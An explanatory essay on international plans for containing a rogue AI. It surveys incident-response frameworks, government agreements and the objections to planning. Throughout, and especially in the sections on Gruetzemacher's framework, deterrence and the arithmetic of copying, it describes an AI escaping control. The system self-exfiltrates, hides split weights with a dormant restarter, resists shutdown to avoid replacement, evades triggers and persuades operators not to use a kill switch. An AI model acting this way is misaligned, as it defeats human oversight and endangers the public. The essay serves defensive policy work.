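# Objections to International Plans for Containing a Rogue AI, and the Replies

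## What an international plan to contain a rogue AI would contain

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. An example is a software agent that copies itself from its developer's servers onto rented machines in other countries and keeps working there after the developer tries to stop it. No single government could reach all of those machines, because a government's legal powers mostly end at its borders. Some researchers therefore propose that governments agree in advance on a containment playbook, a written plan that sets out who does what to stop a rogue AI from spreading and acting. Most of the work on such plans dates from 2025 and 2026, and most of it comes from think tanks and research groups.

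### Terms

Loss of control here means a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, following the 2026 International AI Safety Report by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. This definition excludes a chatbot that ignores an instruction. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, counts any failure of human oversight over an autonomous, general-purpose AI that leads to "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is much broader and includes a system that merely behaves contrary to its instructions. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety group Apollo Research, compared these and many other definitions and found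 no consensus, even on whether people can regain control once they have lost it.

The disagreement would matter in practice because a playbook needs a trigger, meaning the condition that puts all or part of it into effect. Two governments with different definitions could disagree about whether the same incident had started the plan. Stix and colleagues suggest thinking in degrees instead. "Deviation" covers events that do some harm but are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control covers great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great sacrifice. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, with human extinction as the reference case. A containment playbook is useful mainly in the bounded range, since a company's own engineers can probably handle a deviation and nobody would be left to carry out a plan after a strict loss of control.

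Containment means cutting a rogue AI off from the computers, networks and power it needs, without necessarily deleting it. Neutralization means removing it for good, so that governments can safely lift containment. Pre-authorization is advance permission from an authority to take a specified measure once a specified condition is met, without new negotiation. Where no such permission exists, a state may resort to a unilateral measure, taken without the consent of the others it affects. These measures begin after prevention has failed. Prevention covers everything people do to stop a rogue AI from arising or escaping: alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), security, and limits on development.

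### The stages of a response

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the handling of an incident into detection, verification, response and recovery, and splits response into containment and neutralization. The sequence closely follows the cycle that NIST, the US standards agency, recommends for computer security incidents. For a plan among several governments, it helps to treat authorization as a separate stage between verification and containment, because a plan can stall there for non-technical reasons. Governments could probably handle detection and most of recovery separately if they share warnings. Verification, authorization, containment and neutralization require several governments to act together once copies of the system exist in more than one country.

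Suppose the agent on rented servers started in one country and now runs in two others as well. A company will probably be the first to notice. Somani and colleagues point out that detection currently relies on tests before release and on monitoring by the developers themselves, with limited checking by outsiders. Reporting rules then determine how fast the news reaches a government. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists several deadlines. California gives large developers 24 hours where an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York gives them 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice allows two days where an incident has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. These reports go to the regulator concerned,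 so warning the countries where the rented servers are located would need a separate arrangement between governments.

Verification means establishing whether an AI system is behind the activity, whether a person is directing it, and how far it has spread. Investigators also have to work out whether the system is resisting its overseers or whether several systems have accidentally gone out of control together, since the remedies differ. One government can do this for its own purposes. But if it wants other governments to switch off machines in their territory, they need to see the evidence and believe it, and that evidence may be in the logs of a company from a rival power.

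Someone with legal authority then has to order the shutdown. Each government can do this only on its own territory, so the agent's three host countries must each give an order at about the same time. Pre-authorization would settle this, and the options without it are poor. Gruetzemacher thinks no single nation could manage a major, widely distributed incident without either cooperating with other nations or violating their sovereignty.

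Containment has to be joint because a copy that survives in one country can spread again to the others. Neutralization also has to be joint, because governments that lift containment before removing the threat are roughly back where they started. If one of the three countries reconnects its servers early, perhaps because the outage is hurting its economy, it undoes the work of the other two as well. Recovery, the restoration of power, payments and supplies, is mostly national work, although supply chains cross borders and a badly timed reconnection would affect the neighbours.

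### Gruetzemacher's framework as a worked example

Gruetzemacher's framework, from May 2026, matches kinds of incident to containment measures, which makes it a useful example of what the middle of a playbook might look like. Gruetzemacher first separates incidents where people could still regain control from those where they could not. A response plan cannot help once control is impossible to regain, so Gruetzemacher recommends work beforehand, called resilience, to make such cases rarer. For example, robots could stop working unless human-controlled infrastructure periodically renews a cryptographic permission, and power plants could keep a physical shutdown that no software can bypass. The response plan covers cases where regaining control is possible but extremely costly.

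Those cases fall into two groups. In adversarial loss of control, an AI system intentionally works against human control. Accidental loss of control happens without any such intent. For instance, many AI systems might interact too fast for anyone to intervene, as in a stock market flash crash, or a society might come to depend on AI so heavily that it can no longer decide to switch it off.

Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents. A circuit breaker is an automatic, quickly reversible cut-off that acts when activity passes a preset limit. Stock exchanges already halt trading when the market falls rapidly, electricity grids disconnect parts of the network when the frequency strays too far from normal, and nuclear reactors shut down when a safety reading goes out of range. The cut-off separates systems that are driving one another's activity, then people investigate and service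 resumes. If the breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected.

A quick reset would be a mistake against an adversary, who can wait for it. Gruetzemacher therefore calls for escalatory measures, which are deliberate, authorized steps against an adversary that stay in force until somebody has verified that the threat is gone. They are modeled on the escalation ladder of Cold War nuclear strategy, although Gruetzemacher uses the ladder more to keep the response proportionate and decide who may authorize each step than to signal to the opponent. Governments and companies could install circuit breakers now with fairly little political difficulty, while preparing escalatory measures requires the kind of authorization that states reserve for national security.

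Both kinds of measure come in three classes, according to how much infrastructure they interrupt.

| Class | Escalatory measures (adversarial) | Circuit breakers (accidental) |
|---|---|---|
| 0: nothing beyond a single facility | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, use of other AI systems against the rogue one | Automatic kill switches, sealed-off test environments, points where a human must approve |
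| 1: significant restrictions on infrastructure | Splitting or shutting down networks, denial of computing power, a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdown orders from regulators, splitting of national networks, emergency controls on computing |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdown of power and industrial production, with catastrophic side effects | Shutdowns in many countries at once, separation of infrastructure across borders |

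A developer can usually carry out a Class 0 measure alone. The step up to Class 1 is likely to be abrupt. Gruetzemacher expects few incidents in which only two or three data centers need restricting, because a system that has got beyond one building has probably spread to many. If that is right, an incident could go from a company's private problem to an international one without a middle phase in which governments could get used to working together.

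The side effects of Class 2 measures would probably reach billions of people through failures in medical care, food and water. Gruetzemacher therefore reserves them for the point at which humanity is about to lose power altogether, and asks for extremely confident verification and approval from the highest political authority. Gruetzemacher concedes in a footnote that such confidence may not come quickly, and suggests protocols under which the measures would go ahead by default if nobody could reach the people in charge of the infrastructure, which would be the most extreme form of pre-authorization. The framework is also a little inconsistent about whether Class 2 measures should ever be automatic. Its summary lists Class 2 circuit breakers, but the main text generally advises against them because of the harm a false alarm would cause, and allows them only with extreme thresholds.

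Under Gruetzemacher's rule for when a government should move up a class, the damage that justifies a class of measures should be roughly as large as the damage those measures would cause. This is a sensible principle of proportion, but its effect depends on whether one counts the harm so far or the harm expected. Gruetzemacher also describes a "self-exfiltration window", the short period in which a highly capable system has just broken free and still depends on computers that investigators can identify. The system may have done hardly any harm by then. A rule based on harm so far would hold the authorities back exactly when containment is easiest, while a rule based on expected harm would require them to forecast what an unfamiliar system will do. Gruetzemacher seems to lean towards expected harm, at least for Class 2, where the threat is weighed against the damage from the shutdown. A real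 trigger would have to specify which harm counts.

The window is one of four adversarial scenarios, which differ in how capable the system is and how deeply it has embedded itself in infrastructure. A "nuisance rogue" resists shutdown but lacks the ability or access to pose a serious containment problem. A swarm of agents that copy themselves across cloud servers and consumer devices is hard to eradicate even though no single agent is sophisticated. Gruetzemacher reserves the label "rogue AI" for the worst of the four, a capable, embedded system that actively resists containment and has prepared for it. This is narrower than the usual sense.

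After an accident, neutralization may only require shutting down the mechanism through which the systems were coordinating. With an adversary, it could be much harder. In Gruetzemacher's example, a system splits up its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and hides them on consumer devices before containment begins. A small program on those devices monitors the news for signs that governments are relaxing their measures, then restarts the system, which now has information about how its first attempt failed. The only sure remedies would be to keep some of the containment in place indefinitely or to replace the affected hardware, and Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would choose either short of a near-existential disaster. A recovery that restored the infrastructure quickly would still count as inadequate if it concentrated power or closed off later choices.

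The framework has large gaps, which Gruetzemacher acknowledges. It leaves out detection and verification, and it does not discuss how governments would coordinate, which Gruetzemacher calls essential. The choice of measures depends on whether an incident is adversarial or accidental, but the framework gives no guidance on telling the two apart while the incident is happening. The boundaries between classes are also unclear. These omissions are serious for an international plan. The framework lists "coordinated international response" as a single Class 1 measure, yet the details of that response are most of what a cross-border playbook would have to supply. The framework is closer to a list of measures than to a plan that assigns them to particular governments.

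### Other proposals

Somani and colleagues, writing for RAND in July 2025, concentrate on the stages that Gruetzemacher omits. They found that governments lack a common framework for analysing loss of control and do not agree on the best warning signs, and that there are no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition and criteria for detection, that governments track computing resources and consider mandatory reporting, and that developers write escalation protocols and rehearse them. They say less about containment, recommending that developers prepare rapid, flexible measures and that researchers look for better methods, since ordinary cybersecurity tools may not be enough. Stix and colleagues also offer what they call a playbook, but most of it concerns prevention, through decisions about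 which tasks, tools and permissions to give an AI system. Emergency response plans are only one of its several recommendations.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a report from the London think tank Chatham House on how a crisis could lead to global cooperation, gives more attention to diplomacy. Chatham House recommends that states draft modular agreements now so that negotiators don't have to start from nothing in an emergency. It cites the US-led amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, which was fully drafted years before countries adopted it in Kigali in 2016. The precedent is imperfect, because that draft went unadopted for years until it had enough political support, and a rogue AI emergency would not allow such a delay. Chatham House also proposes red lines that activate agreed protocols when crossed, diplomatic back-channels, and cross-border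 teams of technical experts, at first among allies whose AI safety institutes already work together. It also wants kill switches designed into AI systems, and domestic emergency powers that take effect automatically under predefined conditions, with courts and transparency rules to prevent abuse.

Much of this could fill the gaps around authorization and verification. Joint attribution, where several countries investigate together and publicly name the cause of a crisis, would help countries trust evidence that comes from a rival, though Chatham House notes how badly this went over the origins of COVID-19. But Chatham House focuses mainly on the governance that might follow a crisis, and doesn't say which data centers would close or who would order the closures.

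China has gone furthest in writing AI into an existing emergency system. Its Emergency Response Law divides the handling of any emergency into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and rebuilding. In February 2025, a new national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas for mass monitoring and prevention. In September 2025, a national standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into four levels of severity and ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. Zhang and colleagues, who describe the system, judge that Chinese rules so far mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems and leave catastrophes largely uncovered. They put more weight on prevention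 than on emergency response, and would have developers commit in advance to safety measures that apply once a model shows dangerous capabilities.

The Chinese scheme has no separate phase for authorization. That may be reasonable for a domestic system, where the state already has the power to give orders, but the scheme would need such a phase before several governments could share it.

### What exists between governments in December 2026

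The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House calls them "SI incidents", after President Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", while the Chinese State Council calls them "AI incidents" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

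In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a direct alert channel through which the United States and China would promptly notify each other of serious incidents involving their own models, but he gave no start date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). A week later, it was still not public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), published on 21 November. That agreement concerns how armed forces use AI, not how to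 respond to a system that has escaped. Based on what the two governments have made public, the channel would help them share a warning, which is the first stage of a response, but the later stages remain undecided or undisclosed.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November, has more members and a longer text. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments that joined on the first day (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. A day later, the Dutch government's list also included Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The absentees matter more for containment. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did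 not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussions, and that the signers set no shared risk limits.

Two passages of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) come close to the subject of containment. In the first, developers commit to fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down model operations "within their control", including during training and internal use. This is useful for Class 0, but a system that has copied itself onto someone else's servers is no longer within its developer's control. In the second, signers call for rapid alert systems and timely sharing of information about "AI control incidents". They go no further on joint action than seeing value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be".

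On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a non-binding appeal for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

None of these arrangements is a plan for containing a rogue AI. As far as public texts and announcements show, no government has adopted a plan that commits it to work with other states to contain one across borders. Secret understandings are possible, but the Paris signers would have little need to explore whether cooperation helps if they had already worked out the details among themselves.

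Critics doubt that governments should try to write such a plan, for three main reasons. First, they argue that no plan would keep up with a capable AI, which would act faster than governments can and could prepare for measures it knows about. Second, they expect that governments would not carry out the plan against their own data centers. Third, they argue that the plan would create false assurance and weaken prevention, leaving the world less safe than if there were no plan.

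## The case for agreeing on a plan in advance

Most people who want a containment playbook also want better prevention. They argue that prevention may still fail, and that somebody would then have to decide who acts, with or without a plan. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026), for example, calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models, but also for preparation for failed safeguards and severe incidents that cross borders. It cites "the loss-of-control incidents of the past six months" as evidence that once-hypothetical risks have become concrete.

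Similar calls go back at least to 2024. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how ready the US federal government was for three emergencies: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing a powerful model's weights, and users getting around a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. In their loss-of-control scenario, a company's tests show that its new system has dangerous capabilities. The company uses the system for AI research anyway because it fears a less careful competitor would otherwise overtake it, and worried employees don't know whom in government to tell. This invented scenario illustrates how competition could undermine prevention even when the developer has seen the danger. Wasil and colleagues recommended staffed hotlines, an AI emergency unit, response plans with set triggers, and regular drills. Their international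 proposals were brief: unofficial dialogues, agreed red lines, and a fast way to communicate in an emergency.

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zhang Ya-Qin and other AI experts from several countries called on governments in September 2024 to set up institutions for AI emergency preparedness. In 2025, Boudreaux, Vermeer, Horton and Kalra at RAND published *The Case for AI Loss of Control Response Planning and an Outline to Get Started*. Gruetzemacher says it argues that planning is urgent and focuses on the institutions and governance that a response would need. The law scholar Jon Truby asks who could legitimately speak for humanity if officials had to negotiate with an escaped superintelligence, according to *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, the Centre for International Law's notice about his op-ed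 in TIME.

Prevention may fail, and that is a good reason to prepare. But proponents need further arguments to show that several governments should prepare together, and how much effort they should divert from prevention.

### Negotiating during a crisis

The main argument for an international plan is that governments would not have time to write one after an AI escaped. Chatham House expects complete improvisation to be too slow for an AI crisis. It also observes that crises seldom produce new mechanisms and more often activate existing ones. It recounts how, in the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks and finance ministries in the United States and Europe coordinated emergency lending, bank guarantees and bailouts. Those institutions already existed and had the authority to act.

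No equivalent exists for rogue AI, so proponents want to create one or adapt existing arrangements. Chatham House suggests extending the crisis arrangements of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, to shocks caused by AI. It also suggests that the UN's office for digital technology write protocols for cross-border AI incidents. Organizations could adopt such protocols without waiting for a treaty.

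In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered what the United States could do without a plan agreed in advance. In the paper's scenario, a catastrophic rogue AI is spreading around the world and there is no time to start talks with other countries from scratch. That leaves measures with global reach that one country could conceivably take alone, such as shutting down the internet or setting off nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics. Vermeer concluded that none of the options examined was likely to be reliable. The nuclear option would also look like a first strike to other nuclear powers unless the United States had credibly explained its intentions, so even a unilateral measure could depend on communication with rivals. With earlier coordination, many governments could act locally at the same time and probably do less damage.

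Vermeer assumes, without trying to show it, that talks would take too long. The assumption seems right for a capable system that spreads within hours. A group of weaker agents that spread over several weeks might leave time to negotiate, although governments would still lose some of that time to the talks.

How much time a plan saves depends on what it settles. Chatham House sensibly proposes to make drafting easier by letting states postpone the difficult questions of enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty until they approve the agreement, but for containment those questions are probably the slowest part of the negotiation. A draft that left them open would give officials common definitions and wording, but in the emergency they would still have to settle whether one government can have a data center in another country switched off. Chatham House accepts that using any prepared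 commitment would depend on political will at the time, and it thinks binding global action on autonomous systems is "decades away at best". The time-saving argument is therefore strong for a plan that includes pre-authorization and considerably weaker otherwise.

### Comparing a plan with improvisation

Nobody can write a plan that covers every way an AI system might escape. Peter Huang took part in a crisis simulation described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*. He said "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual" and thought it seemed impossible to develop a comprehensive one, but he still found the workshop valuable as a starting point. Similarly, proponents generally think that an incomplete plan may be better than having officials work everything out during the emergency, and that critics should compare it with that alternative.

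Whether a plan is better than improvisation depends on how each affects the chance of an uncontained escape. That chance is *q*(1 − *s*), where *q* is the chance that a rogue AI escapes and *s* is the chance that governments then contain it. Suppose, for illustration, that improvisation would succeed 10% of the time and a plan would raise this to 25%. The plan would still fail three times out of four, but it would cut the chance of an uncontained escape by a sixth, provided that escapes did not become more common.

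A plan might make escapes more common if it made developers or governments careless. If it raised the chance of containing an escaped AI from 10% to 25%, it would do more harm than good only if it also made an escape over 20% more likely, because 0.90 ÷ 0.75 = 1.2. If it raised the chance of containment only from 10% to 12%, making an escape just over 2% more likely would cancel the benefit. The comparison therefore clearly favors planning where a plan would greatly improve the chance of containment, but where it would barely do so, as critics expect with a highly capable AI, even slightly weaker prevention could outweigh the benefit.

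A plan could also work less well than improvisation during an incident. It might commit governments to a measure the system had prepared for, or make officials slow to abandon instructions that weren't working. Proponents can reduce this risk by treating the plan as a set of options, roughly like Chatham House's modular agreements, but officials would then need time during the incident to choose among the options.

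### Less capable systems and the first hours

Gruetzemacher thinks researchers have neglected incident management because many assume a rogue AI would be unmanageable. That assumption fits the worst of Gruetzemacher's four adversarial scenarios much better than the other three, since only the worst involves a system that is both highly capable and deeply embedded. A less capable system might make mistakes that investigators could exploit, and a highly capable one may still be vulnerable during the self-exfiltration window.

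An AI system may also have a reason to try to escape before it is ready. Gruetzemacher suggests that a system that expects its developer to replace it soon may take significant risks. It could have a poor chance of escaping now and no chance later. If such attempts are common, governments could contain a larger share of incidents.

This argument depends heavily on early detection. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Gruetzemacher expects that, without significant new regulation, only developers will be able to stop an adversarial incident before it requires restrictions beyond a single facility. An international plan would help in the first hours only if the developer quickly told a government and that government quickly told others. Systems with limited abilities can also be hard to contain, as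 Gruetzemacher's swarm of simple agents illustrates.

Even with these limits, the argument counters the claim that planning is pointless because humans could never contain a superintelligence. A plan could be useless against the most capable systems and still be worth having for less capable ones. Its value depends on how often incidents are manageable, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

### Emergency cut-offs in other fields

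Proponents often note that societies already rely on automatic emergency shutdowns. Gruetzemacher models circuit breakers for AI on those in stock markets, electricity grids and nuclear reactors. A trading halt, for example, interrupts a fall in share prices that can steepen as investors react to one another's sales. In all three fields, people set the limit in calm conditions, so nobody has to negotiate when the system reaches it.

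The comparison holds fairly well for accidents in which AI systems drive one another's activity, since disconnecting them could stop the process in much the same way. The examples also show that governments and companies will accept expensive automatic interruptions if they agreed on the conditions in advance.

It holds much less well for a rogue AI that works against its overseers. Unlike a reactor, a rogue AI could deliberately hold its activity just below the limit, tamper with the monitoring, or copy itself elsewhere before the cut-off acts. Of Gruetzemacher's examples, the stock market comes closest to this problem, since traders who see a halt coming may hurry to sell before it. But traders mostly want to protect their money, whereas a rogue AI might want to defeat the safeguard. Gruetzemacher proposes separate escalatory measures because of this difference.

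The trigger is another weak point. Instruments continuously measure prices, frequencies and reactor temperatures. For AI, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators, including scheming, manipulation and deception. These are useful, but investigators have to infer them from a system's behavior, and a deceptive system would try to make its behavior look harmless. An exchange or a plant operator also has the authority to act within its own system under existing rules, while an international AI cut-off would need several governments to accept the same trigger and the resulting economic losses.

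Fields with human adversaries offer a better comparison. Wasil and colleagues draw on counter-terrorism and cybersecurity, where governments find it worthwhile to prepare even though attackers study the defenses. In the response to WannaCry, a ransomware attack that spread worldwide in 2017, technical experts could communicate outside the constraints of ordinary diplomacy, and Chatham House takes this as a model for AI. These cases are good evidence for building contacts and practising together, but weaker evidence for automatic shutdowns across borders, because much of the response in these fields depends on human judgment during the incident.

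### Deterrence and the readiness of leaders

Gruetzemacher also argues that preparation could discourage an AI system from trying to escape. If societies could survive a shutdown of their infrastructure, leaders would be more willing to order one, and a system planning a takeover would expect stronger resistance. Vermeer leaves deterrence and persuasion out of the technical assessment but considers them likely to be critical parts of an overall strategy.

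The deterrence argument assumes a system that compares its options. Such a system would try to escape if *pV* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*, where *p* is its chance of success, and *V*, *F* and *S* are the values it places on success, the outcome of a failed attempt, and staying under human control. So it would try only when *p* is greater than (*S* − *F*)/(*V* − *F*). If *V* is 100, *F* is 0 and *S* is 30, it needs a chance of success above 30%. Containment measures lower *p*, and a credible plan might deter the system by keeping *p* below that threshold.

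But if the developer is about to replace the system, the system may value staying under control almost as little as a failed escape. With *S* at 1, any chance of success above 1% would be enough for it to try, so a plan would have to be nearly perfect to deter it. The threat of replacement might lead to early, badly prepared escapes that governments could contain, but it also makes deterrence less likely to work.

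A threatened system might also act sooner. Governments would need years to build reserves and agree on procedures, and a system that expected its chances to fall during that time would have a reason to act before they finished. Alternatively, the system might wait and hide better. A plan can deter only a system that knows about it, and one that knows the triggers can try to avoid them. In that case deterrence would replace some clumsy early attempts with better-prepared later ones, which are harder to contain. The delay would have some value, since developers might discover the problem or replace the system. Whether the overall effect is good probably depends on how well developers use that time.

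The case for deterrence is stronger between states than against a rogue AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on the Cold War to argue that the United States should discourage AI-fueled conflict by making its AI ecosystem more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' military uses of AI. Governments have territory, populations and long records of behavior from which others can estimate what they fear. Nobody knows what a particular rogue AI would fear losing, or whether it would weigh its chances consistently. Deterrence is probably the weakest of the proponents' arguments, and the case for planning doesn't depend on it.

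The argument about leaders is stronger because it requires no assumptions about how an AI system thinks. A head of government who expects a shutdown to cause hunger and deaths in hospitals will hesitate to order it, perhaps until it is too late. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to strengthen supplies of food, medicine and power before any incident. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but Gruetzemacher reports that no state has acted on their findings. The public also doesn't know whether US plans would work if the whole country lost critical infrastructure. These preparations would also help after an ordinary cyberattack or natural disaster, so they could be worth the money even if no AI ever escaped.

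Leaders who believe a shutdown would be bearable may order one too readily on a false alarm. In a joint response, the least prepared country could also delay the others, since its leaders would have the most to lose from a shutdown. An international plan would therefore have to consider each participant's food and power supplies as well as its data centers.

### Modest and ambitious plans

Proposals differ greatly in what they require of governments. The modest ones include contact points, shared definitions and warning signs, and joint exercises. Chatham House recommends exercises to build "muscle memory" among decision-makers, and RAND has already run some with a simulated US National Security Council committee, including the one described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). CNAS (2025), a security think tank in Washington, recommends contingency planning for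 AI scenarios so that the US government can adopt policies faster. None of these measures requires a state to give up control over anything on its territory.

Gruetzemacher's proposal is among the most ambitious, with simultaneous shutdowns in many countries under protocols negotiated beforehand. To pre-authorize these, a government would have to agree, before knowing the circumstances, to close facilities that its economy might depend on.

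Chatham House proposes that companies synchronize their responses to agreed red lines, including by shutting down models. A company can stop its own models in several countries without a treaty, so this could take effect sooner than an agreement between states. A shutdown would not stop copies on machines the company doesn't control.

The objections to planning don't apply equally to all these proposals. A fast-moving AI might escape a coordinated shutdown, but its speed is hardly a reason not to keep an up-to-date list of whom to call. Governments can join an exercise without closing any data centers. False assurance may be a greater problem with modest plans than with ambitious ones, since a hotline could make the public think that governments have a response ready when they have only agreed to talk.

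Modest plans also save the least time. Contact points would speed up the warning, and exercises would probably help officials make decisions faster, but governments would still have to negotiate the shutdown during the crisis. Of these proposals, only pre-authorization would remove the need for that negotiation. It is also the hardest for governments to accept, and the one a capable AI would have the most reason to prepare for.

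## The objection that a capable AI would outrun any plan

Pre-authorization would save governments the time they would otherwise spend negotiating, but critics think a capable AI would still outrun them. The full argument has five steps:

1. The AI system acts faster than officials can verify an incident and decide what to do.
2. While they decide, it copies itself onto machines in many places.
3. It has read the containment playbook, or can infer roughly what governments will do, and prepares for it.
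4. Some copies stay inactive until governments lift their measures.
5. One surviving copy is enough for the system to spread again.

Critics usually raise only one or two of these five points. The point about inactive copies comes mainly from Gruetzemacher, who wants governments to plan anyway.

### Yudkowsky and Soares, MIRI, and Hinton

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that warns against building superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans in every kind of ability. According to The Spectator, they argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence could copy itself everywhere, so that nobody could switch it off. An AI that had to trick or bribe people would still be vulnerable, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it would have other options, such as emailing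 a laboratory instructions and payment to make a plague that only the AI could cure. Such an AI might not need to hide, because governments would be afraid to shut it down.

MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) puts more weight on speed. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and MIRI expects smarter-than-human AI to be drastically faster than people at thinking in general. It also expects AI systems to modify and improve themselves quickly. If so, a plan based on tests done before a system escaped could be out of date by the time governments used it. But the comparison with neurons overstates the practical advantage, because an AI still has to wait for file transfers and laboratory work, which faster thinking doesn't shorten much.

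Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, has a different objection. In September 2026 he told CNN that a "kill switch" for AI would not work in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). He argued that superintelligent systems could persuade people not to use it, according to ZN.UA's Ukrainian-language report *Аварійний вимикач не спрацює, треба, щоб ШІ «любив нас більше за себе»*. Hinton was discussing US bills, one of which would leave the final decision on an emergency shutdown to the Department of Homeland Security. His point applies equally to a plan among several governments, and it doesn't depend on speed or copying, because even a system confined to one building could avoid shutdown if it could persuade its operators not to use the switch.

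None of these critics opposes international action on AI. Malo Bourgon, who leads MIRI, told Canadian members of parliament that an "off-switch" means having the technical, legal and institutional capacity to restrict the development of the most powerful systems, according to the record on openparliament.ca. Governments would use it before anyone built a superintelligence. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined about 400 scientists in asking for a global organization that would write standards for containing AI models with hacking abilities and keep a record of containment failures. In an interview published the same day, Hinton said of an AI takeover that "you don't get a second chance". His two views are compatible, since containment standards could help with today's models even if no switch would work against a superintelligence.

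### The arithmetic of copying

Critics worry about copying because an escaped system could multiply while governments decide what to do. Suppose, for illustration, that one copy escapes and the number of copies doubles every 6 hours. If governments take 72 hours to verify the incident and authorize a shutdown, there will be 2^12 = 4,096 copies by then, compared with 16 if they take 24 hours. The speed argument is therefore partly an argument for pre-authorization, since deciding two days sooner would cut the number of copies by a factor of 256. It is an argument against planning itself only if the AI spreads so fast that even a pre-authorized measure would come too late.

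The calculation also assumes that the system never runs out of computers. If copies doubled every hour, the same formula would give about 5 × 10^21 of them after 72 hours, far more than the number of computers in the world, so growth would slow long before then. If the system could reach only 500 suitable machines, doubling every 6 hours would fill them in about 54 hours. The system would add no copies during the last 18 hours of deliberation, although the existing ones could do a lot of damage in that time.

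Suppose governments have a 99% chance of finding each of those 500 copies, independently of the others. The chance that they find them all is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, and on average they miss five. For a 95% chance of finding them all, they would need about a 99.99% chance of finding each one. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, told the news agency AFP that if AI spread a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine), responders would have to stop every copy at once, "device by device by device", according to RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026).

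The 0.7% depends heavily on the assumption that each copy is found or missed independently of the others. Suppose instead that governments use a single scan that has a 99% chance of working and finds every copy when it works. Each copy still has a 99% chance of discovery, but the chance of finding them all is now also 99%. Real searches would fall between these two cases. Identical copies on similar machines would tend to be found or missed together, while copies that differed would be closer to the independent case. But when a search fails because of a weakness that affects all the copies, it misses hundreds of them instead of five.

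Both calculations count more clearly against eradication than against containment. Eradication fails if one copy is left, whereas containment only has to keep the copies from spreading and acting. If defenders remove a share *r* of the active copies in each 6-hour period and the rest double, the number of copies is multiplied by 2(1 − *r*) per period, so it falls whenever *r* is above one half. Defenders who removed 60% of the copies every 6 hours would shrink the population by a fifth each time, although they would have practically no chance of finding all 500 in one sweep.

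Repeated sweeps may miss inactive copies, which don't spread but give searchers little to notice. If every copy stayed active and equally easy to find, the sweeps would eventually remove them all. If five inactive copies survived and governments reconnected everything, there could be 500 again within about 40 hours. Dormancy is probably a bigger problem for a plan than the number of copies, but it mainly affects when governments can safely lift containment. They could restore services in stages while they kept searching. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting data centers in a diagnostic "safe mode", and thinks containment might hold if power came back while networks stayed disconnected. It would be hard to keep networks disconnected for months, and the AI might stay dormant for longer than the public would tolerate.

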